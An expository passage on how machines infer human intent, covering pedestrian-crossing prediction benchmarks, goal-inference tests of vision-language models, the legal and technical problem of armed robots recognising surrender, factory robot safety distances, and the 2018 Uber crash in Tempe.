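Vision-language models can attempt the task without any special training. *Seeing Beyond Frames* tested one on a harder part of JAAD that leaves out bystanders, and a program trained for the task took a similar test a year later:

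| | Accuracy | Predicted crossings that happened | Crossings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025), based on Google's Gemini | 73% | 96% | about 69% |
| *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) | 74% | 76% | 92% |

The two are about equally accurate but make opposite errors. The Gemini-based program rarely raises a false alarm but misses about three crossings in ten, and a missed crossing is the worse mistake for a car. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) reports that including the car's changing speed and the timing in the prompt raised such models' accuracy by up to 19.8 per cent.

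### Why "will cross" is easier than "means harm"

Although researchers often call this task intention prediction, the programs predict an action. A woman at the kerb may want to cross but wait for a gap in the traffic, while a man standing next to her may be waiting for a bus. In *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding*, Rasouli and Kotseruba (2024) treated whether a pedestrian wants to cross and whether they will cross as separate questions, and trained four programs on each using the PIE dataset.

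| | Will this person cross in front of the car? | Does this person want to cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Yes, no | Yes, no, unsure |
| Source of the correct answer | What the person did | Votes by people who watched the clip |
| Balanced accuracy from guessing | 50% | 33% |
| Balanced accuracy of the four programs | 75–85% | 41–45% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates for each possible answer, so always giving the most common answer scores no better than guessing. The programs were much better than guessing at predicting crossings, but only slightly better at judging what people wanted. Nobody asked the pedestrians what they wanted, so some of the errors in judging this may reflect disagreement among the voters.

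The programs also changed their answers within a couple of seconds. The program that best predicted crossings was right about 91 per cent of the time when Rasouli and Kotseruba averaged its predictions for each person. When they required it to give the same answer throughout, its accuracy fell to 80 per cent. Accuracy at predicting what people wanted fell from 72 to 55 per cent. A robot that kept applying a rule about intent to such answers could alternate between treating a man as a threat and leaving him alone.

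Judging whether someone means harm is even harder than predicting whether a pedestrian will cross a road. A pedestrian either crosses or doesn't within seconds, so the video shows whether a prediction was right. If a man lowers his gun and nothing else happens, the video doesn't show whether he had planned to shoot and changed his mind, or had never meant to. Crossing a road is also a single kind of event in a known place, whereas there are many ways to hurt someone. Pedestrians rarely try to hide what they are about to do. When a prediction is uncertain, the car can usually slow down with little harm. Even so, predictions about pedestrians can fail badly, as they did when a self-driving test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

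### Can current models infer goals from video?

One way to find out is to make videos in which the goals are known. Ying, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics*, generated 500 animations in the style of the 1944 film. A program gave each of two shapes a goal, such as moving an object to a corner or stopping the other shape from doing so, and simulated how they would push and collide. On 100 test animations, people correctly identified the goals 78 per cent of the time and the relationship between the shapes (friendly, neutral or hostile) 89 per cent of the time.

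Ying and colleagues also built an inverse planner, SIMPLE. It guesses the shapes' goals, relationship and strength, simulates what would happen, and compares the result with what it observed:

P(observed paths given guess) = e^(−β × total distance between observed and simulated paths).

It then revises the guess where the two differ most. SIMPLE was more accurate than every other program in the test, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading vision-language model of 2025. It did about as well as people in most kinds of scene, but when two shapes were trying to move the same object to different places, it identified only 59 per cent of the goals, while people identified 76 per cent. SIMPLE was also given the exact paths of the shapes, which a robot would first have to work out from its camera images.

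A network that had learned from the animations without simulating anything did worse on the scenes of competition. It misjudged the relationship between the two shapes in every one, often taking them for partners. Two shapes pulling on an object from opposite sides move along with it, much as two shapes carrying it together do. A robot could make the same mistake with two men struggling over a gun, and conclude that one is handing it to the other.

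Tests with more realistic video also cover beliefs. A man who points a real gun he believes is a toy has a very different intent from one who knows it is loaded. *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025) describes an earlier test of 600 questions about goals and beliefs. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision-language model, was very good at recognising true beliefs but consistently failed on goals and false beliefs.

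Newer models do better, at least on intent. *SocialReasonBench* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 532 six-option multiple-choice questions about scenes from the video game *Detroit: Become Human*, including scenes of conflict and coercion. Most of the answers come from the game's script and its record of alternative storylines, rather than from viewers' opinions about what a character wanted. The models were fairly good at recognising intent and predicting behaviour. They were worse at working out what had caused an outcome, or what would have happened if a character had chosen differently, and they often picked an answer that matched something conspicuous in the picture.

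The *PsycheMME* test (October 2026) similarly found that models differ less in recognising what is in a video than in deciding what to do about it. All eight commercial models scored above 88 per cent on "grounding", which covers what the video shows. Their scores varied more on what people needed, when to respond and how. Gemini 3.6 beat an earlier Gemini model by only half a percentage point on grounding but by almost 13 points on choosing an action, so this harder part is improving.

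People also make mistakes on such tests. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) adapted an experiment that psychologists use to study whether babies understand goals. Adults watched a video and chose which of two pictures showed what would happen next. 75 out of 100 chose correctly when the video showed a living agent, and 81 when it didn't. A model that scores 80 per cent on a test like this does about as well as people.

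### Surface patterns

A model could get many of these answers right without inferring anyone's goals. If most people who raise their hands in its training videos are surrendering, it can learn to associate the gesture with the word "surrender", and will then be wrong about a man who is stretching.

Some models seem to use the images very little. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026) tested 16 vision-language models on tasks that required them to signal to others and interpret the signals of others. Changing the images hardly affected one model, and another gave better signals with no images. Both were small, with about 8 billion weights each, so these results may not apply to the leading models.

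But people may rely on surface patterns too. In their maze experiment, Baker and colleagues also tested the simple rule that the dot's goal is whatever it last moved towards. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with people's ratings, compared with 0.97 for the full inverse planner. The rule and the planner gave similar answers for most of the animations, so a high score on the whole set is weak evidence that people, or models, are reasoning about goals.

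The exceptions were animations in which the dot's last step was equally consistent with A and B. The simple rule rated A and B about equally, but people thought A was nearly twice as likely, because the dot had earlier gone around the wall when it could have taken the shortcut to B. The armed man presents the same kind of problem, since a lowered arm is ambiguous and the useful evidence comes from what happened before.

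Researchers could test video models in the same way, with pairs of clips that begin differently but end in the same movement. In one clip a man would lower his gun after an order to drop it, and in the other he would lower it after a friend reached out to take it. A model that gave the same answer for both would be relying on the last movement alone. If actors played the scenes, researchers would know the correct answers, but an actor pretending to surrender may do it more clearly than a frightened man with a real gun.

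## Recognising surrender: armed robots from 2006 to 2026

A soldier who raises his hands to surrender depends on the enemy to recognise the gesture, and international law obliges the enemy to try. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids attacks on anyone who is hors de combat, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture or incapacity. It covers a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", provided he commits no hostile act and does not try to escape.

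An engineer could write this as a rule with three predicates:

protected = (clearly expresses an intention to surrender) and (commits no hostile act) and (does not try to escape).

None of the three conditions refers to a weapon. A man can surrender with a rifle still slung on his back, or put his rifle down only to free both hands to throw a grenade. The last condition also requires judging intent, because a soldier who starts to run may be escaping from his captors or just from shellfire.

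The article also protects people whom the attacker should, in the circumstances, have recognised as out of the fight, so failing to look is no excuse. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note by the British campaign group Article 36, says attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target isn't protected. A related rule forbids "denial of quarter", which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

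Buchan's *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* traces the protection of people who surrender to the lack of any military need to attack them. This protection also saves lives on the winning side, whose soldiers would otherwise have to fight on. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law*, a guide from the Geneva institute DCAF, divides surrender into the attempt, its processing and its completion. A machine that recognises raised hands has dealt only with the attempt, and somebody still has to take the prisoners.

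### From seeing a soldier to recognising a surrender

Critics of armed robots mostly asked whether a machine could tell soldiers from civilians. Few examined surrender in detail before *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015). Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, took the title from ED-209's order in *RoboCop*.

Sparrow grants that machines may learn to find military targets. A tank looks different from a car, and there may be no civilians near a submarine. A robot might even identify soldiers by counting every human-sized heat source within half a metre of a firearm's radar reflection as an enemy. But to recognise surrender, it must also tell that a soldier has dropped the weapon, left cover and raised both hands. Under the heat-and-radar rule, a man who drops his rifle at his feet and puts his hands up still counts as an enemy, because the rifle is within half a metre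 of him.

The gesture itself can be hard to see from a drone. At a distance of 100 metres, the wide-angle camera in the earlier examples covers a strip 200 metres wide with a picture 1,920 pixels wide. That is about 10 pixels per metre, so a man is about 17 pixels tall and his forearm is one pixel thick. A zoom lens would show more detail, but if the camera is directly overhead, raised arms still point at the lens and look much shorter than they do from the ground.

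Signals also vary. A tank crew that wants to surrender typically turns the gun turret backwards, opens the hatches and climbs out on top. A submarine surfaces and flies a white flag, or its crew uses an underwater telephone. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed signal. Customs differ between countries too, and the two sides in a war may not share the same ones. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising an intention, or really three, each of which builds on the one before:

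1. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control.
2. He intends to signal this, so that the enemy perceives it.
3. He intends the signal to be so plain that missing it would be negligent or unreasonable.

A man who drops his rifle in despair, alone in a cellar, may have given up without signalling anything. One who briefly lifts a hand above the edge of a trench has signalled, but can't expect everyone to notice. Sparrow includes the last intention because surrender works a little like a promise. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, and a soldier who sincerely and plainly signals surrender becomes, by doing so, someone nobody may attack.

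The task is often easier than this analysis implies. People who want their intent to be unmistakable choose signals that take little insight to read, which is why armies use white flags. A robot doesn't have to work out all three intentions if the signal is conventional and the soldier is sincere.

It is hard for a robot to judge whether a surrender is sincere. Pretending to surrender in order to attack is a form of perfidy, which the law forbids because it makes soldiers stop trusting real surrenders. A robot that accepted every raised hand would be easy to exploit, since troops could put their hands up whenever it came near and start fighting again once it left. It might recognise the trick if they opened fire at once, but to attack them the next time they raised their hands, it would need to be very confident that both surrenders were fake.

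That confidence is hard to reach because few surrenders are false. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 surrenders are false, and that a program detects 9 of those 10 but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sincere ones. It would flag 9 fakers and about 50 people who had really given up, so a robot that fired on everyone flagged would kill more than five sincere people for every faker.

Sparrow also suggests that soldiers might surrender to a robot that can't take prisoners because surrendering would protect them and they would lose nothing by it. If no human unit arrived to collect them, they would be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time. The side using the robots might then come to regard every surrender to a robot as a trick.

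### How often a robot may be wrong

People miss surrenders too, so Sparrow considers three standards for calling a robot reliable. In the invented example below, of 100 surrenders, soldiers in battle miss 10, soldiers who make every reasonable effort miss 4, and the robot misses 6.

| Standard | What the robot has to match | Does this robot pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Actual soldiers | How soldiers perform in the field, including careless ones | Yes |
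| Reasonable expectation | Soldiers who make every reasonable effort to check | No |
| Perfection | Almost no missed surrenders | No |

The choice between the standards depends on why it is wrong to attack someone who has surrendered. If the rule is meant to reduce the harm of war, the robot in the example should replace the soldiers, because fewer people would die. If each surrendered soldier has a right to careful treatment, an army owes him just as much care when it sends a robot instead of a person. Sparrow thinks one could also argue for requiring near perfection, since there is no obvious upper limit to how well a machine could recognise things. He doesn't choose one. Even the lowest standard is hard to apply, because the people who could best testify that a soldier missed their surrender are often dead.

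Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that armed robots should be compared with actual soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire while a target is uncertain. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted that they had needlessly hit civilians or damaged their property.

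Arkin's point about waiting is a good one, because a machine that nobody minds losing would not have to rush as the players in Joshua Correll's shooting game did. The survey is less relevant because it measured how soldiers chose to treat people, and a calm robot could still fail to recognise a white flag.

Arkin also designed an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against written rules. It permits the attack only if no rule forbids it and at least one requires it. A ban on shooting people who surrender is easy to add, but it has no effect unless some other program can tell when a person has surrendered.

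Legal writers have also compared autonomous weapons with human soldiers. *Beyond the Ban*, by Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, compares how well each complies with the law of war. *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) answers critics who argue that such weapons can't pick up the subtle cues that distinguish a fighter from someone trying to surrender. It concedes that the weapons have real limitations, but considers them a further step towards less brutal warfare.

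Current practice provides limited support for this defence. Armies typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians and with a human supervisor who can intervene, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A missile can't surrender, so success in shooting down missiles is not evidence of how such a weapon would treat infantry.

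### Four ways around the problem

An army could try to avoid the need for a robot that recognises surrender. Sparrow examines four ways to do this.

The simplest solution is to require a person's approval before every attack. If the robot sought approval only in doubtful cases, it would attack without approval whenever it wrongly rated surrender as very unlikely. But a robot that always needs approval is useless when the enemy jams its radio, or when events move too fast for a person to decide well. Armies want autonomous weapons largely for those situations. By the American military's definition, a robot that needs approval for every attack would not be an autonomous weapon.

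Another approach is to limit what the robot attacks or what it fires. John Canning, an American naval engineer and early advocate of this approach, proposed in 2006 that armed robots should target the enemy's weapons rather than the people who use them. He later imagined robots that could disarm soldiers by destroying their rifles with diamond-tipped saws. Such robots would mostly have to recognise objects rather than judge intentions. Sparrow objects that a shot powerful enough to disable a tank's gun or a plane's missile rails may also kill the crew. So-called non-lethal weapons sometimes kill too, and people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked even with rubber bullets.

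A robot could avoid attacking people who have surrendered by attacking only those who are firing. Troops would soon learn to stop firing when it came near, which is legal. The robot could still keep them from firing by staying in the area, but it could not attack units that were moving or lying in wait.

An armed robot could also attack only other machines. Sparrow agreed that this would remove the problem, provided the robot could tell a crewed tank from an uncrewed one, but he thought it would leave armies little reason to build such weapons. The war in Ukraine has weakened that objection. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026) reported for CNN, in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, that by April 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry aimed to intercept at least 95 per cent of incoming missiles and drones, and that countries in the Middle East were firing $4 million missiles at $50,000 drones.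 A cheap weapon that attacked only drones would be very useful to Ukraine and to those countries.

Armies could also change how people surrender. If every unit carried a beacon that sent an agreed radio signal, a robot would only have to detect the signal. That might work for ships, aircraft and tanks. Expecting every infantry soldier to carry a beacon is less realistic, and poor militias almost certainly wouldn't. The beacon would also have to become the only valid way to surrender to a robot, because otherwise the robot would still need to recognise raised hands and white flags. That rule would allow a robot to kill a soldier who had lost his beacon, even if he was waving a white flag in plain view.

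Sparrow has most hope for the last option, which is to use autonomous weapons only where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. A robot might reliably detect a tank's reversed turret or a warship's flags and lights. Surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry in a city or a jungle. Under this restriction, armies would have to give up many of the uses they want these weapons for.

### Time between launch and impact

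Some weapons may not need to recognise surrender, because the person who launches them can check. Sparrow says these weapons are on a "tight leash". They travel fast or over a short distance, and choose among a few targets that someone is already watching. He compares them to torpedoes, which people don't consider unethical even though they can't recognise surrender. A torpedo can take as long as forty minutes to reach a distant ship. If the crew surrenders during that time, their deaths are a tragedy but not a war crime, because the ship was a lawful target when the torpedo was launched.

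A weapon on a "long leash" might patrol a wide area of sea for weeks and attack any military ship it finds. No person checks whether a particular target has surrendered, and the weapon can't. Sparrow gives two reasons why a low overall risk may not make this acceptable. First, an attacker may owe reasonable care to each person he might kill, so a calculation made before launch about ships in general may not be enough. Second, an army that sends out a weapon to which nobody can surrender comes close to denying quarter. Whether it does so depends on whether the rule requires armies to protect the opportunity to surrender or only forbids them to deny it on purpose.

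The number of possible targets matters as well as the time. Suppose each of *n* ships has an independent chance *p* of surrendering while the weapon is active. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.01, the chance that at least one ship has surrendered is 1 per cent for a single ship but about 39 per cent for fifty. If launching the weapon counts as attacking every ship it might strike, the commander may well have attacked someone who had surrendered, however good the weapon's sensors are.

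Sparrow admits that he is "conflicted" about weapons on a long leash, but the ICRC is not. It holds that the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, so the commander must make sure at that moment that every strike the weapon could make while active, anywhere in its area, would be lawful. That may be possible if the target is a radar station, which stays a military target, but a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by raising his hands or falling wounded. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

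The two approaches differ on a fast weapon that chooses among several soldiers under observation. Under the tight-leash argument, an army could use it if the operator had checked that none of them was surrendering. The ICRC would ban it because it targets people. The difference matters less for a drone whose operator picks one soldier and lets software follow him, because the ICRC doesn't consider a weapon autonomous merely for "locking on" to a chosen target.

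### Surrender to drones in Ukraine

Since 2022, Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to machines with no enemy soldier in sight. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) discusses an early Ukrainian project, "I Want to Live", that invited them to do so. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin used gestures to plead with the operators of a drone. According to The Wall Street Journal, they decided to spare him, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines.

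In the summer of 2025, two Russians put their hands up in front of Ukrainian drones and armed ground robots and followed the orders they received. A pilot several miles away controlled the machines, Kottasová and colleagues report. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, believes this was the first time anyone had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, though the claim is hard to check.

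A video from January 2026 shows three Russians coming out of a shelter with their hands raised in front of a robot with a machine gun. Attack drones had been striking at them. Human operators watched their movements, and the men then went to Ukrainian positions, where soldiers took them prisoner, according to Jauns.lv's Latvian report *Krievu okupanti padodas ukraiņu sauszemes robotam. Ukrainas aizstāvji publicē operācijas video*. Zougla.gr's Greek report *Ρώσοι στρατιώτες παραδόθηκαν σε ουκρανικό ρομπότ μάχης* says the robot had AI features for detecting and tracking targets. Those features could have helped an operator find the men, but they are not evidence that the robot could tell they had surrendered.

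Ukraine announced a much larger surrender in the autumn of 2026, saying that an operation with robots and explosive-filled armoured vehicles had led to the capture of more than 250 Russians. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026) report in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* that people controlled the robots from command centres far behind the front and that Ukrainian soldiers guarded the prisoners. CNN could not verify the video or the claims.

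In the cases described in enough detail to tell, a person recognised the surrender. These cases show that soldiers will surrender to a remote-controlled machine and that it can lead them to someone who will take them prisoner. This partly answers the worry that robots can't accept a surrender, but it isn't evidence that software can recognise one. Other cases may also have ended differently and never become public. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information doesn't always establish how far people were involved in a particular attack.

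Ukraine therefore works around the problem by keeping a person in charge of its ground robots, and Zinkevych wants that to continue. "The final decision must always be made by a human," he told CNN, asking how anyone could be sure that AI would tell a friend from an enemy. But pilots are scarce, radio links fail, and President Volodymyr Zelensky claimed in April 2026 that drones and robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. The pressure to automate more of the work is therefore strong.

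The Ukrainian cases do suggest a way to make automatic recognition easier, because the operators gave orders and watched what happened. In the terms of inverse planning, each order a person obeys is more evidence about his goal. Suppose someone who is sincere obeys any given order 95 per cent of the time and a faker 60 per cent of the time. If the responses are independent, five obeyed orders multiply the odds of sincerity by

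(0.95 ÷ 0.60)⁵ ≈ 10.

A man who obeys an order that would ruin a fake surrender, such as walking away from his rifle into the open, gives better evidence of his intent than one who obeys an order a faker could easily follow. A robot could give such orders through a loudspeaker if it had time to wait and the man could hear and understand it.

### Sparrow's forecast eleven years later

In 2015 Sparrow expected robots to have difficulty recognising surrender for "perhaps the next several decades". He wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light. He was too pessimistic about computer vision, since detectors now find people and weapons in live video. If the camera is close and the view is clear, recognising that a man has dropped his rifle and raised both hands probably no longer requires a scientific breakthrough.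 The conventions that tank and submarine crews use to signal surrender are written down, so a large model trained on text may well have learned them too.

His forecast has held up better for intentions, which the programs in the 2024 pedestrian tests could barely judge. Newer models do better, but researchers have tested them mostly on animations, films of traffic and video games. As of 2026, there appears to be no public collection of videos of sincere and feigned surrenders for comparing programs, though armies may have made such comparisons in secret. Ukraine's drone recordings could supply real examples, many at the relevant distances and angles, but most would show people who survived.

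### The United Nations talks at the end of 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements for a possible set of rules. The group's chair called them a "monumental result" at a preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia argued that existing law already applied and saw no convincing reason for new restrictions. It wanted each state to decide how to keep its weapons under human control.

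Campaigners hoped that the treaty's review conference, in Geneva from 16 November, would go further. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for a one-year mandate to negotiate binding rules. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. The treaty's 128 members decide by consensus, so one objection can block a proposal. Ukraine probably has more experience of surrender to robots than any other country. It was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

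The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had voted the month before, in a UN committee, to call for negotiations.

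The drafts have contained little about surrender. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, specifically forbids attacks on civilians with autonomous weapons but doesn't mention people who surrender. It protects them only indirectly, by requiring every use to comply with the law of war. It would also have states ensure that someone can deactivate a weapon in time, which could save a surrendering soldier if an operator was watching.

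In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC warned that it could hardly imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not seriously endanger those who surrender. It proposed banning any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and limiting other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

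This wording would spare engineers the hardest task, recognising when a person has given up, because the weapon would never be allowed to target people. But tanks and warships have crews, who can also surrender. A weapon that targets tanks would still have to recognise a reversed turret and open hatches as signs of surrender, or an operator would have to notice them and stop the weapon in time.

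## Safety rules a robot can measure: factory robots and self-driving cars

An industrial robot arm can crush a worker who steps in front of it. Long before anyone proposed banning weapons that target people, factory engineers dealt with this danger by writing rules about things a simple sensor can measure. They did not try to make the arm understand what workers were doing or intended to do.

The simplest protection is a fence with a switch that cuts the machine's power when someone opens the gate. A light curtain replaces the fence with a row of parallel infrared beams, and the machine stops when anything blocks one of them. With an emergency-stop button, a person does the recognising and can press it for any reason. Each device only has to detect the state of a gate, a beam or a button. Because these devices can break, engineers usually wire them so that a cut cable also stops the machine.

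A fence also keeps out people who could usefully work beside the robot. Safety standards that require the robot to stop before it touches anyone made it possible to remove some fences, according to *Flexible sensor concept and an integrated collision sensing for efficient human-robot collaboration*. Without a fence, the robot needs a set distance from people at which it must stop.

### How far away is far enough

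ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization published in 2016, allows four ways of sharing a workspace. The robot can stand still while a person is there, let the person guide it by hand, limit how hard it can hit, or keep its distance. Engineers call the last of these speed and separation monitoring. It requires a minimum distance between the person and any dangerous moving part, which *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) breaks down into its terms:

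S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h and v_r are the speeds of the person and the robot, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. Suppose an arm moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it allows for | Distance in this example |
|---|---|---|
| v_h(T_r + T_s) | The person keeps walking until the robot is still | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
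| v_r T_r | The robot keeps moving before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | The robot travels while it brakes | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | A hand gets past the sensor before detection, and the measured positions of person and robot are slightly wrong | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

A rule such as "stop if a person is within one metre" can come from arithmetic like this. The formula also adds distance to allow for a slow or inaccurate sensor. If a camera system takes an extra 0.3 seconds to find the person, the person walks another 0.48 metres and the robot moves another 0.30, so the arm has to stop for anyone within 1.87 metres. Such a sensor can still be safe if the factory has enough floor space.

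*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* calculates a safety distance of 0.236 metres for a common arm, the UR10e, before adding any allowance for the sensor. But the calculation assumes that the arm can stop from a top speed of 5 metres per second in 0.1 seconds while travelling only 5 centimetres. An arm that braked evenly from that speed in that time would travel 25 centimetres, which would raise the total to about 0.44 metres.

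The formula contains one assumption about behaviour. If the system doesn't measure how fast a person is moving, it uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 4 metres per second would cover 1.60 metres in the example instead of 0.64, and the safe distance would increase to 2.05 metres.

Otherwise, the calculation doesn't depend on who the person is or what they want. The arm stops in the same way for a technician bringing it a part, a lost visitor and a saboteur. This makes the rule reliable, but it would be useless to a robot guard, which would have to tell a robber from a hostage standing the same distance away.

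*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* explains that designers often set a factory robot's speed for the worst collision possible at that workplace, which makes every job take longer. Many systems recover some of the time by adjusting the robot's speed to the zone a person is in. *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes a robot that runs at full speed while the person is in the green zone, slows down when they enter the yellow one and stops when they enter the red one.

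Researchers have tried to recover more of it with better perception. The deep-learning framework locates people in the workspace so that the robot can speed up when they are far enough away. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes telling people apart from machines, so that a robot needn't slow down for another machine as it would for a person. Both ideas make the robot more useful, but they bring back the recognition problem. A light curtain stops the arm for either a trolley or a worker, but a program that misclassifies the worker as a trolley may let the arm keep moving.

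The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated requirements from ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the revised standard requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in 2011. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that the standard does not apply to military robots or consumer service robots, though their designers can borrow its principles.

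### Why a car can't stop for everyone nearby

A car that followed the factory rule would hardly move, because it would have to slow down for almost everybody on the pavement. At 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared takes about 3.4 seconds to stop, and a pedestrian can walk 5.4 metres in that time. Stopping on a road can also cause harm. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped and blocked other cars (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*).

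Driving software therefore has to predict who will stay out of the way. In tests, programs can predict fairly well whether someone will cross, but the prediction often depends on how the software classifies an object. A person waiting to cross is likely to walk into the road, unlike a parked van, though both may be motionless.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software registered at each moment.

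The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 107 metres away. Even within the limits Uber had set on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, it needed only about 40 metres to stop. The trouble lay in how the software predicted her path:

1. It gave each detected object a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other".
2. It assigned a goal to go with the label. A vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, for instance, would normally be heading along that lane.
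3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go.
4. If the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and started again.

The software assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", so it treated the object as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have predicted that a pedestrian would cross elsewhere, but only if it had kept the label "pedestrian" long enough to measure the person's movement, and it never gave the woman that label.

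| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between that lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
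| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

Even when a label lasted more than an instant, it didn't help much, because the software then assumed that she was travelling with the traffic. A person walking across the road at 1.4 metres per second covers 5.6 metres in four seconds, which is more than the width of a lane. If the software had kept her positions and ignored the labels, it would have had good evidence that something was crossing the road.

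When the software finally registered an emergency, it did nothing for a second. Uber had built in this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The driver was supposed to take over in an emergency, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. By the time the delay ended, the car could not avoid a collision within Uber's braking limits, and the software was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually. The car hit her at 39 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have cut the speed to about 18 mph if the brakes had taken hold at once, but Uber's limit on sudden braking ruled this out.

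The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software disabled whenever it was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked ideally. The braking system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

The NTSB identified the probable cause as the human driver, who was looking at a phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The board also blamed Uber's poor safety management, Arizona's weak oversight, and the woman's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks and trained its drivers to watch for them. Drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing this. But Uber hadn't built that knowledge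 into the part of the software that assigned goals.

After the crash, Uber changed its software to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk and to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also removed the one-second delay. In the company's simulation, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Some of that improvement came from better recognition, but much of it came from keeping the earlier positions.

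### A proof that depends on perception

Seven months before the crash, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed driving rules that a computer could check mathematically. They worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five common-sense rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, give way to a driver who won't, even when you have priority, take care where you can't see, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

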